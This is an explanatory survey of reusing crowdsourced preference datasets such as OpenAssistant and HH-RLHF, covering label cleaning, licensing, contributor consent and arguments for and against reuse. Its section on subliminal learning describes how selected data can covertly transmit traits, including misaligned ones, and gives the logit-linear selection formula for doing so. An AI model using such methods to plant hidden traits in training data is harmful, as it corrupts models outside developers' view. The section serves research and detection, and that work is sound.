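Flipping labels seems to have helped PLC-DPO even without artificial errors. On the original UltraFeedback labels, its average win rate over four sets of prompts was 59.0%, which fell to 51.6% when Cho and colleagues removed its ability to flip labels. Removing the tie option lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points. PrefCleanBench's methods flip a suspect pair completely, while PLC-DPO flips it in proportion to the evidence, an approach that also came out better in the earlier arithmetic.

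Most of these win rates come from a single reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. When Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead, the methods ranked in the same order, but PLC-DPO's advantage was smaller. For a larger Qwen model's answers to the same 80 prompts, its win rate over ordinary DPO was 61.3% instead of 76.9%. On 200 prompts from another test, its lead over Liang and colleagues' method shrank to a quarter of a point.

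### Tracing harm to individual pairs

The methods so far ask whether a label looks wrong. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, ask instead whether training on a pair makes the reward model worse at a small set of comparisons that the researchers trust. An influence function estimates this without retraining the model once for every pair:

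influence of a pair = −(gradient on the trusted set)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient on the pair)

A gradient lists how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. H describes how those gradients change as the parameters move, and its inverse gives the change in the trained model when one pair gets slightly more weight. A positive result means that giving the pair more weight would increase the error on the trusted set, so the pair is harmful.

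H is far too large to compute for a model with eight billion parameters. Min and colleagues approximate it and compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 pairs then takes about 11 hours.

The first experiment tested the method on 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, with some labels flipped to favour longer or more flattering answers. Each kind of bias needed its own trusted set. The one for length contained pairs in which the better answer was also short. The method ranked a biased pair above an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with about 60% for most of the alternatives. It also found more of the biased pairs than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms.

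Then they applied it to the original crowdworkers' labels and had people check the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence, along with 100 random ones.

| Pairs checked | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method found nearly four times as many wrong labels as random checking did. Of the 100 labels it flagged, 47 were wrong and 38 were correct. Flipping all 100 would therefore give a net gain of only nine correct labels, so removing the flagged examples or having someone read them makes more sense.

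The random sample suggests that about 13% of the helpfulness data are plain mistakes. This is well below the published estimates of 25% to 39% and close to the 16% ceiling implied by Yeh and colleagues' reading. The sample has only 100 pairs, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 7% to 21%. In another 18% of the pairs, neither answer was better, and a method that counts those pairs as errors will give a much higher noise rate.

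As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, a number that a small research group could collect, but they have to resemble the data being cleaned. When the trusted set came from HelpSteer2, the 80% figure fell to 62%. Someone cleaning OpenAssistant would probably need to judge at least 50 of its comparisons rather than reuse comparisons from a dataset labeled by paid annotators.

### People and models together

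Liu and colleagues at the company Skywork ran by far the largest cleaning effort, starting with 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. They kept 26 million and trained eight reward models on them. The best model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, nine times its size, averaged 73.8.

The first stage covered under a million pairs, including all those people had originally labelled. Annotators checked a sample using search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the annotators' decisions as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for more like them.

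The second stage checked the remaining pairs automatically. It kept a label if both a reward model trained only on the human-checked pairs and another source agreed with it. The other source was either the best model from the first stage or a group of LLM judges.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs didn't improve on a reward model trained on the small starting set. In smaller experiments on a single round of cleaning, filtering with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

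The amount of help that annotators received made a large difference too.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Notes on what a good answer needed | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Notes, search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The conditions in the second row are close to those Anthropic's crowdworkers worked under. Having new people read the same pairs unaided would probably recover little, and someone with a limited budget might do better to have fewer pairs checked with proper tools. But the annotators skipped pairs they couldn't decide on and prioritized questions with objective answers, so these gains are weaker evidence about matters of taste.

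Liu and colleagues also tried to reuse the 14 million discarded pairs. They flipped those for which the evidence favoured the rejected answer and added them to the training data, which raised the best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. This seems to contradict PrefCleanBench's result, but the flips were probably far more accurate. In one check, agreement with the new labels was 92%, well above the 70% or so at which flipping should beat removal. They call the gain "purely empirical" and say they lacked the resources to verify the flipped pairs properly. They also measured it on reward models, which only have to choose the better of two answers, whereas PrefCleanBench trained assistants that could copy the worse one.

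More than 99% of the 40 million pairs contain text from language models, so the project mainly demonstrates how to clean machine-written data. It offers owners of older crowdsourced datasets a procedure in which people carefully check a small sample and models extend those decisions to the rest.

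## What later projects reused, and under which licences

Open models released in 2025 and 2026 are still trained on data from OpenAssistant and Aya, but developers often keep only the prompts and replace the volunteers' answers with ones generated by a language model. HH-RLHF is now used mainly to test new training methods.

### Seeds and ratings

Guanaco's instruction dataset consisted entirely of OpenAssistant conversations. Other researchers soon used a smaller selection of the conversations as a seed for producing more data.

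In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta took 3,200 English prompts from OpenAssistant, each with the answer that volunteers had ranked first. They trained one model to predict the prompt from the answer, then used it to write an instruction for each of about 500,000 passages of web text. They trained another model on the same 3,200 pairs to answer prompts, used it to grade the results, and kept the best for training. Most of the final text came from web pages, but the volunteers' answers shaped both the instructions and the grading.

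Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a similar seed in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where a model grades its own answers and then trains on the resulting preferences. To teach the model to grade, they had it score competing OpenAssistant replies and kept only the evaluations that ranked the replies in the same order as the volunteers had. This left 1,630 training examples. Any preference the volunteers shared, such as for long replies, could therefore affect how the model later graded its own answers.

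*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from Nvidia, used OpenAssistant's ratings for a separate purpose. The researchers trained a model to predict ratings for qualities such as humour, creativity and toxicity, then used it to rate other conversations, including some from HH-RLHF. Finally, they trained an assistant to write answers that matched a requested set of ratings, so a user could ask for more or less humour. Few other crowdsourced datasets could have supported this, because most record only a choice between two answers. Nvidia soon paid for its own ratings, which it released as HelpSteer.

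### What the open models kept

The Allen Institute for AI has done the most to keep OpenAssistant in use. Its Tülu 2 mixture included 7,708 OpenAssistant conversations, each the path through a conversation tree that reviewers had rated highest. Tülu 2 dropped Dolly, which had been part of the first Tülu mixture. Tülu 3 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) included 7,132 examples from OpenAssistant and 100,000 from Aya, and other developers then reused parts of that mixture.

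| Instruction mixture | OpenAssistant examples | Share of the mixture | Aya examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 2024 | 7,132 | 0.76% | 100,000 |
| Apertus, 2025 | 7,047 | 0.17% | None listed |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, 2025 | 6,800 | 0.30% | 98,597 |
| Apertus 1.5, 2026 | 7,028 | 0.19% | 17,467, synthetic |

The numbers in the first column are similar because Olmo 3's developers took Tülu 3's selection, and both Apertus mixtures took theirs from OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model. These mixtures are therefore weak evidence that several teams independently examined OpenAssistant and judged it worth keeping.

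*Apertus* (2025) sets out the data selection rules for the Swiss family of open models of the same name. The developers excluded datasets with non-commercial, share-alike or unclear licences, and material from sites that had opted out of AI training. They name Reddit and Stack Exchange among the sources they ruled out, so the policy would exclude SHP. They also filtered out text that mentioned "Open Assistant", "Anthropic" or "OpenAI", to stop the model from copying another assistant's style or getting confused about who made it. OpenAssistant's volunteers had sometimes answered in the character of an assistant with that name.

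A year later, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists nearly the same number of OpenAssistant examples as the first version. It no longer lists WildChat, which had supplied 298,556 examples to that version.

For the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute kept the OpenAssistant and Aya prompts but replaced the volunteers' answers with reasoning and final answers written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The volunteers had written no step-by-step reasoning for a model to imitate. Hugging Face did much the same for SmolLM3, using Qwen3 32B to generate reasoning for some Aya prompts. This supplies the missing reasoning but discards what made Aya unusual, which was answers by fluent speakers in languages that models handle badly.

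Olmo 3's developers also tested the effect of each source by starting with 100,000 reasoning examples and adding up to 100,000 from one source at a time.

| Training data | Average of nine tests | Chat | Following instructions | Programming (HumanEval) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 39.2 | 19.0 | 35.7 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| With Aya | 41.9 | 30.2 | 39.6 | 30.5 | 36.0 |
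| With WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 38.5 | 48.8 | 28.7 | 38.4 |

Both additions improved chat a great deal, but they lowered scores on one programming test and raised them on the other. OpenAssistant's contribution can't be separated from WildChat's, but it was probably small, since the final mixture has 12 times as many prompts from WildChat. Because all the answers were replaced with new ones, the results also don't show whether the volunteers' writing would have helped.

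Human votes have largely disappeared from the preference stage of these models. Olmo 3's preference data includes 1,762 OpenAssistant prompts and 4,078 from Aya, but its developers built the pairs by matching a strong model's answer with a deliberately worse one. Apertus's developers generated most of the answers with five language models and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. For 72,698 prompts on controversial subjects, including some from PRISM, they instead used Qwen3 32B to grade each answer against a charter of 11 principles that they had written. They then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly approved of the principles. However, people agree more easily on a principle such as "preventing harm" than on a particular answer, which is what PRISM's annotators judged.

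*Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) reuses Dolly in a collection of 502,818 records in five European languages, built for commercial use. The collection contains 14,979 Dolly records, of which 6,004 are in English and the rest are translated into German, Spanish, French or Italian. Two annotators per language graded samples of 50 translated records and on average approved 93% to 100% of them. This suggests that the translations are good, but it is weaker evidence that the records are factually correct, because the annotators were chosen for their knowledge of the language.

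The same collection uses a separate set of harmful prompts from the Aya project. Baiamonte and colleagues kept the English, French and Spanish prompts, generated safe answers with an open model, and had people review and correct every example. In one example, a bookshop owner wants to discourage a customer whose wheelchair blocks the aisles, and the new answer suggests rearranging the shop.

### HH-RLHF as a test bed

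Researchers proposing a new training method need data that others know, and many still choose HH-RLHF. Fu and Xue (2026) used its helpfulness data in *TPMM-DPO* to study repeated rounds of DPO. Usually, the model from one round becomes the reference model for the next, so errors can build up. Their method instead blends the models from all earlier rounds into a steadier reference.

One later project trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 chosen answers, then ran three rounds of DPO with 12,000 pairs. In its main tests, the project swapped 10% of the labels at random. In those tests, GPT-4.1-nano preferred the final model's answers to the instruction-tuned model's 68.4% of the time.

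The 10% figure understates the noise in the first round because some of the crowdworkers' labels were already wrong. If 25% were wrong, swapping one label in ten would leave 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% wrong. With the 13% error rate that Min and colleagues found in their random sample, about 20% would be wrong after the swap. In later rounds, the model wrote new answers and a reward model, UltraRM, chose between them, so only the prompts still came from HH-RLHF. UltraRM had been trained partly on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data.

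Other studies use even less of HH-RLHF. Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback in their main comparison and took only test prompts from HH-RLHF. Readers may therefore learn little about the crowdworkers' labels from results reported "on HH-RLHF", and they have to check whether the study used those labels.

### The terms on each dataset

| Dataset | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and notices, and mark changed files |
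| Aya Dataset | Apache 2.0 | The same |
| HH-RLHF | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Dolly | CC BY-SA 3.0 | Give credit, and share adapted versions on the same terms |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | CC BY 4.0 for prompts, CC BY-NC 4.0 for answers | Give credit, and make no commercial use of the answers |

All of these except the Arena answers allow commercial use. In later Arena releases, each answer remains subject to the terms of the company that made the model. A developer who wants only the prompts can avoid those terms by generating new answers.

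Databricks created Dolly so that companies could use it freely, but Apertus's rules exclude it because its licence, CC BY-SA 3.0, has a share-alike condition. Baiamonte and colleagues accepted that condition and released their translated version under the same licence. Nobody has settled whether a model trained on share-alike text counts as an adapted version of it, which is part of the difficulty. Apertus's developers avoided the question by leaving the data out.

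A publisher may advise against some uses that its licence permits. On its page for HH-RLHF, Anthropic says the comparisons are for training reward models and warns against supervised training of dialogue agents on them, which it considers "likely to lead to harmful models". The pair in which both answers help a user rob a neighbour shows why. A reward model learns only that one answer is less bad, while a model trained to imitate chosen answers learns to help with the robbery.

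Researchers have often ignored this warning. Dettmers and colleagues trained a model on the chosen answers, as did Yeh and Li in the first step of their benchmark. Fu and Xue did too, but they used only the helpfulness data, where the danger is smaller. DPO differs because it also learns from the rejected answer. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, DPO on HH-RLHF slightly improved the model's safety score.

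### Missing and mistaken licences

The licence on a download page may not be the one the dataset's creators chose. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins for *The Data Provenance Initiative*. On popular hosting sites, they found that more than 70% of licences were missing and more than 50% of those given were wrong. The wrong licences were often more permissive than the creators intended. The problem grows when someone combines several datasets and puts one licence on the whole collection, so Apertus's developers checked the parts of each mixture separately.

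Even a correctly licensed dataset may be restricted by the terms of the model that wrote its text. For example, a dataset's creators can release GPT-4's answers under Apache 2.0, but OpenAI's terms still restrict anyone who wants to train a competitor on them. Baiamonte and colleagues checked both the licence of each dataset and which models had produced its text. They rejected 45 of 59 candidate datasets, most of them because a proprietary model with restrictive terms had written some of the content. They judged the licences of Apertus's instruction data acceptable, but not the origin of its text.

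Their check relied on papers, dataset pages and code repositories, and they acknowledge that it can't establish origins with certainty. It would miss a ChatGPT answer that a volunteer had pasted into OpenAssistant, or an employee into Dolly, without disclosing it. Some developers now publish this information for each source. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, includes a table of each public dataset's terms and, where known, the model that generated its answers.

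Strict licence rules can lower a model's performance. Apertus's developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Tülu 3's mixture, first after removing only test questions and then after also removing data with unsuitable licences. The average score on 13 tests fell from 0.443 to 0.417. They call this a necessary trade-off between compliance and capability.

The loss came entirely from two versions of the MMLU exam, where scores fell from 0.538 to 0.391 and from 0.513 to 0.253. The other scores rose slightly on balance, including those for school maths and truthfulness. A likely cause is the removal of FLAN v2, which the developers list among the non-permissive parts of a related mixture. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, FLAN had raised MMLU scores more than any other single dataset. If so, the drop reflects the loss of one collection of exam-like tasks and has little bearing on crowdsourced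 conversations, most of which have licences that would pass.

### What contributors agreed to

Kilcher and colleagues report that OpenAssistant's users "were fully informed about contributing to a public dataset" and could choose whether to be named in the acknowledgements. The project described its aim as giving everyone access to a good chat model. Volunteers who contributed on these terms had clearly agreed to publication. They could hardly have known that developers would keep their questions but replace their answers, or use their rankings to train a model to judge its own answers, although the licence allows both.

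Chatbot Arena shows visitors a notice that it collects their conversations and may distribute them, with a request not to enter private information. People who came to try a free chatbot may pay less attention to this notice than people who came to build a dataset. SHP contains comments from Reddit users who were never asked for their consent.

Public conversations can also contain personal data. OpenAssistant's reviewers could flag messages that contained it for moderators to examine. LAION also barred datasets proposed for the project from including private individuals' names, addresses, phone numbers or medical information. Reviewers can easily spot a phone number, but they may not notice when a story about an unnamed colleague identifies someone to people who know them.

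Contributors can also reveal their own identities. According to its Hugging Face page, the first OpenAssistant release attaches a user ID and a date to every message. Anyone can use the ID to gather everything one person wrote, and a few hundred messages about someone's job, town and hobbies could be enough to identify them, even without a name. Deleting the IDs would reduce this risk, but it would also make it much harder to find a contributor's messages if that person later wanted them removed.

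### Taking text back

A contributor who later wants to withdraw their data has few options. Apache 2.0 grants an irrevocable copyright licence, so people who already have the data may keep using it. European data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances. An organisation that made the data public must then take reasonable steps to tell others using it about the erasure request, but it may not know who they are.

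Even while the project was running, the software kept the text of messages that moderators deleted and only marked them as deleted. Kilcher and colleagues explain that such messages "are not exported for training". However, the project published a separate file of messages filtered out as spam, and its second release includes a file with deleted messages. These files are useful for studying moderation, but a volunteer whose message a moderator had deleted could still find it online.

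Copies are a bigger obstacle to removing someone's messages. Another account on Hugging Face has a full duplicate of the first OpenAssistant release, including the spam file. If LAION removed the messages from the original, they would remain in the duplicate until its owner deleted them. The same text may also be in Tülu 3 and the mixtures that borrowed from it. Converting a conversation tree into training examples often discards the user ID, so the developers of those mixtures would need to search for the wording. Models already trained on the text would not change unless someone retrained them.

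Website owners have more influence over reuse than individual contributors do. Apertus's developers exclude datasets from sites that have opted out of AI training, so one decision by Reddit can remove the comments of millions of people, including any who would have been happy to share them. OpenAssistant volunteers have no comparable way to opt out.

Mozilla Data Collective, which launched in November 2025, tries to settle the terms of use before anyone downloads the data. Contributors can share data openly, require attribution, restrict it to research or education, limit where people may use it, or ask for payment (Gillin, 2026, *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*). The idea came partly from Common Voice, for which more than half a million volunteers have supplied speech recordings. A single set of terms no longer suited all of them, because some had begun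 to ask who profits from open data while others still preferred fully open licences.

This arrangement lets contributors choose a licence, which OpenAssistant's volunteers could not do because they all contributed under the same one. But communities often decide together, and a member who disagrees may find it no easier to withdraw than before. Research-only terms would also keep data out of mixtures like Apertus's, whose developers accept only licences that allow redistribution and commercial use.

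## Arguments for and against reuse in alignment research

When an open licence permits reuse, whether researchers should choose crowdsourced data over newer data depends on what they are studying. A dataset with many human mistakes is well suited to testing a method of finding mistakes, but it is a poor choice for training an agent to book meetings.

### Cost and open inspection

The simplest argument for reuse is that the data is free and anyone can read it. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, writes that very little high-quality reinforcement-learning data is public and that other new labs buy closed datasets from brokers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, write that companies with popular chatbots can also train on their users' conversations, which leaves open researchers far behind.

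Outsiders can't check closed data. They found the doubtful labels in HH-RLHF and the votes against refusals in Chatbot Arena because they could read those records.

The best reply is that a dataset is easy to download but can take a lot of work to make trustworthy. Skywork's annotators needed a good deal of help before their checks improved the data much, though removing disputed pairs automatically takes less work. The argument for reuse is strongest for researchers who study labelling errors, because they need the original mistakes and can skip the cleaning.

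### Comparable experiments

If two papers train the same model on the same pairs, a difference in their results probably comes from the training methods. Recht (2026) makes a general case for sharing data in *The World Is Something We Make*. He draws on an essay by David Donoho, who attributes much of AI's progress to "frictionless reproducibility", a culture of shared datasets, open code and friendly competition. Recht traces the pattern from digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s to protein structure prediction.

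His argument is about open research as a whole, and it doesn't fully apply to old preference data. A handwritten digit or a protein structure has a right answer that someone can check. HH-RLHF has no verified labels, so a method can score well on held-out pairs by predicting the crowdworkers' mistakes. Papers that report results "on HH-RLHF" may also have used different parts of it.

The first problem requires a small test set that people have checked carefully, and researchers can fix the second by publishing the exact records they used. With both in place, there is a strong argument for reusing datasets to compare training methods or error detectors, as Yeh and Li did with 13 cleaning methods. The argument is much weaker for reusing them to decide which assistant is better.

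### The contributors' work

Another argument for reuse is that OpenAssistant's volunteers donated their time so that others could use the results, and letting the data fall out of use wastes their work.

But contributors have already done the work, and training a worse assistant doesn't make up for their effort. Reuse may also preserve little of what they contributed, since developers often keep only the prompts and discard the answers, which took more work.

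The argument is strongest when the work would be hard to replace. One person wrote all of Aya's Zulu records, and a developer who discards them may have no other Zulu instructions by a fluent speaker. When a dataset consists of English questions that thousands of people could write again, the argument supports preserving and documenting the dataset more than training on it.

### Human origin and subliminal learning

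A fourth argument is that text written by people is free of the habits of other language models. Some habits are easy to spot, such as stock phrases, but an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025 suggested that others are invisible. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

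1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often says "cat".

Nobody who read the numbers would expect this. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour, so the effect isn't limited to harmless tastes.

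However, the student usually picks up the teacher's traits only if both start from the same base model. Nief and colleagues found that the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) also had to be similar in training and testing. In one test, a student trained on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

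Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can take. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disputed this conclusion after tuning the learning rate separately for each rank.

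| Student, trained on a cat-loving Qwen model's numbers | Sequences | Answers naming cats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all weights trained | 25,800 | 3% |
| Qwen, LoRA of rank 1 | 25,800 | 87% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 1 million | 57% to 80% |
| Llama, LoRA | 1 million | A few per cent |

With 500,000 sequences, the effect was strong even when Feng and colleagues trained all of Qwen's weights. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but the same data can be harmless or influential depending on the training recipe.

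Ordinary prose can also transmit a trait. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model fond of something such as Catholicism answers everyday instructions, and filters remove any answer that seems to refer to it. Students still pick up the fondness, even those from other model families. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about 1 in 200 records, so this variant probably depends partly on clues that the filters missed.

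These results are a good reason to value human-written answers. If a developer replaces OpenAssistant's answers with a chatbot's, the new answers may be more accurate but may also carry traits that a reviewer can't see.

Collecting data from people only partly protects a dataset from model influence, however. Language models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and people supplied only the prompts and the choices between answers. OpenAssistant contains an unknown amount of text pasted from ChatGPT. A model can also influence a dataset without writing any of it, if it is used to select which records to keep.

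Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, call their method of doing this logit-linear selection. They give a model an instruction that describes a trait, then measure how far the instruction shifts the model towards the chosen answer in each preference pair:

weight = [log P(chosen, with the instruction) − log P(rejected, with the instruction)] − [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)]

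Suppose that telling a model to love owls raises the log-probability of a chosen answer about tax by 0.03 and of the rejected answer by 0.01. The pair's weight is the difference, 0.02, which is far too small for a reader to notice, but thousands of such pairs all push the student in the same direction. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected subsets of real preference data that made models answer in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish, or behave like an evil ruler. The same subsets worked across different families of models.

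Feng and colleagues tried this on crowdsourced data and kept the human labels. They scored 32,939 pairs from OpenAssistant, 327,976 from SHP and 112,878 from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, then trained on about 14,000 to 15,000 from each. At most seven prompts mentioned owls, but training a small model on the SHP selection with DPO made it more likely to put owls in its stories. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16, which kept the model closer to its starting point, made the effect stronger.

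In these experiments, researchers deliberately selected pairs for one trait. A quality filter selects for something else, so any accidental effect would probably be weaker. But the result undermines the assumption that human text with human labels stays free of a model's influence after a model has filtered it.

Researchers can test for the problem with SALVE, a method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026). SALVE searches for the instruction that would best explain a dataset. It first finds a string of numbers that works like a system prompt, then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. On number sequences from teacher models with a favorite animal, 18 of the 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. SALVE also recovered descriptions of sycophancy and misalignment from selected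 preference data. Running SALVE on a dataset before and after cleaning would show whether the filter had added a trait that the method can describe.

Human-written data is most valuable to researchers who study how models influence one another, because they need a comparison group that no model wrote or filtered. A random sample of Aya or Dolly comes much closer to that than anything a chatbot produced. Someone who only wants a useful assistant may find a correct machine-written answer worth the risk.

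### Old answers and old preferences

The main argument against reusing the answers is that today's models write better ones, so training a strong model to imitate the weaker answers could make it worse. The evidence is mostly indirect, since Olmo 3's developers didn't test the volunteers' original answers alongside the new ones.

Better answers are now possible, which is a strong argument against training a general English assistant on answers from 2023. The argument is weaker for languages that models still handle badly, and it hardly affects research on detecting bad answers. It doesn't apply to the prompts, because a good question remains useful when its old answer is outdated.

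Preference labels become outdated in a different way, because they compare answers from the models available at the time. Workers who compared answers from an early Anthropic model were choosing between two fairly weak texts. A reward model trained on those choices has few examples comparing strong answers, where the remaining errors may be subtle.

People's standards can also change. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, warn that a dataset records preferences at one moment, while laws, technology and ideas about inclusion keep changing. They argue that this is plausible but don't measure how fast it happens. Some preferences probably change very little, such as the preference for answers that don't invent sources.

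Their remedy is to collect preferences on a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, as organisers of information-retrieval competitions do. Old data would be useful for this, because researchers could show HH-RLHF's original pairs to new annotators and compare their answers with the old labels to see which judgements have changed. The objection is therefore strongest against using those labels to decide how a current assistant should behave.

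The contributors' narrow demographics affect what they ask as well as what they prefer, so keeping only the prompts doesn't solve every problem. Yeh and colleagues cite findings from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries. Women and non-binary participants discussed LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older participants were more likely to bring up elections and travel. A dataset written mostly by young men will tend to have fewer questions on these topics, and collecting new answers won't add them. This matters most for research that claims to describe people in general, and much less for a study of whether a model can spot a false date.

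Open contribution also lets people corrupt a dataset deliberately.

### Tasks instead of documents

*There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) raises the more basic objection that conversations are the wrong kind of data for current work. Hall argues that developers were lucky with pretraining, because Wikipedia's editors, programmers and millions of others had already published the text it needed. He says the later stages of training now concentrate on agents, which act through software and learn from tasks rather than documents.

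Hall defines a task as something a model can attempt repeatedly from the same starting point. A task needs a world for the model to act in, an intent (what somebody wants done), tools, and a grader that judges the result. Aya's question about the capital of Bahia has an intent, and a program could check the answer, but the model can only reply. Most crowdsourced conversations lack even a simple grader.

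Software is the main exception, because programmers routinely record the state of a project, the reason for each change and the tests it must pass. Most of these records still can't become tasks. Hall describes how researchers built SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, from pull requests (proposed changes to a program).

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Pull requests from 12 Python projects | Over 90,000 |
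| Accepted changes with a linked issue and a changed test | 11,407 |
| Tasks that could actually run | 2,294 |

About one in 40 survived. OpenAI later paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of the finished tasks, who flagged more than two-thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI kept a set of 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were broken too. Hall concludes that making tasks looks "less like curation and more like manufacturing".

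If he is right, better filtering will never turn HH-RLHF into training data for agents. Other open developers agree about the shortage. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) lists open environments for reinforcement learning among the field's most neglected research questions.

One reply is that people can build the shared resources that are missing. OpenEnv gives developers a common format for packaging a task environment so that others can run it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes one such environment, in which an agent schedules meetings. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when requests gave a calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when requests described the calendar in ordinary language.

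That gap also suggests a modest use for crowdsourced prompts. Part of the difficulty is working out what a person means, and old datasets contain many requests in people's own words. Someone would still have to build an environment, tools and a grader for each request, so the prompts would save only a small part of the work.

The better reply is that Hall is writing about how to train capable open models, while much alignment research concerns what a model tells people. Agents also have to decide whether to refuse, admit a mistake or correct a user, and researchers can study those decisions in their simplest form in conversations. But conversations can't show whether a model that refuses to discuss a burglary would also refuse to order the tools for one. Hall's argument is therefore nearly decisive for research on agents' actions, but fairly weak for research on honesty, flattery or disagreement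 between annotators.

### Whose judgement a cleaned label records

Most of these objections depend on the data being bad or out of date, but another concerns how it is cleaned. When a committee of reward models flips a crowdworker's label, the dataset records the models' preference, yet later users may still describe it as human feedback.

Yeh and colleagues explain that this could matter because a model's judgement depends on its training data, which may represent only some people, and because LLM judges can favour certain styles of presentation or rely on invented facts. Removing disputed pairs is less drastic than flipping them but has a similar effect on the dataset as a whole. It leaves mainly the human choices that the models already agreed with, so a model trained on them has less chance to learn where people and models differ.

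Majority voting can underrepresent minority preferences, even when every voter is a person. Suppose that 30% of users prefer brief answers, and that a project labels each pair by a majority vote of randomly chosen annotators. The brief answer wins 30% of the time with one annotator, 22% with three, 16% with five and 8% with eleven. Adding annotators reduces careless mistakes, but it also makes the minority's preference rarer in the labels.

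The effect of cleaning preference data by majority vote depends on why annotators disagree. When Yeh and colleagues' annotators disagreed about HH-RLHF pairs, it was nearly always because their tastes or standards differed, not because someone had made a plain mistake. Majority voting on pairs like these mostly favors one taste over another. A single reward model already handles such hidden differences badly, and deleting the minority's votes removes the evidence that they existed.

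The strongest answer is to have models find doubtful pairs and people decide what to do about them. Yeh and colleagues recommend this, and Skywork's tests of human checking support it. Automatically flipping every flagged label corrupts the correct ones that a model flagged by mistake, while a human reviewer can leave those unchanged.

In combined review, the reviewers see only what the models flag, so they will miss any mistake that the models share with the crowdworkers. Checking a random sample as well would catch some of these mistakes. A small group of similar reviewers could also replace the original contributors' judgement with their own tastes, as thoroughly as a model would. Letting reviewers mark a pair as a matter of taste, and keeping every vote, would reduce that risk.

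Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that human oversight is critical to keeping AI systems aligned with human values. One commenter on their post replied that a model able to accurately predict what a human committee would say could use its prediction instead of consulting the committee. That may be true, but developers can establish the model's accuracy only by comparing its predictions with what people say, and they would have to repeat the comparison as people's views changed.

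The objection to cleaning is strongest in research that measures human values or the variety of opinion, because cleaning may remove votes that the study is meant to record. The objection is weak when a label favors a response that contains an arithmetic error.

### Collecting something new

Three proposals for new data each address a different weakness of the old datasets.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues want people to keep donating conversations so that the data doesn't go out of date. Their ShareLM plugin, a browser extension, records volunteers' chats with open models. It holds each conversation on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours, during which the volunteer can rate or delete it. A script removes names and phone numbers before publication. Volunteers can later ask for a conversation to be removed, although the developers warn that someone may already have copied it.

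The wider ShareLM collection has over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models, but most of its named sources are existing datasets, including HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. It leaves out OpenAssistant because people wrote both sides of those conversations. The ShareLM plugin had few users when Don-Yehiya and colleagues described it. Ten people in a trial rated it 4.7 out of 5 for ease of use, but their average score for how often they used open models was only 2.7. Since the plugin didn't support closed models, it missed much of what people ask chatbots every day.

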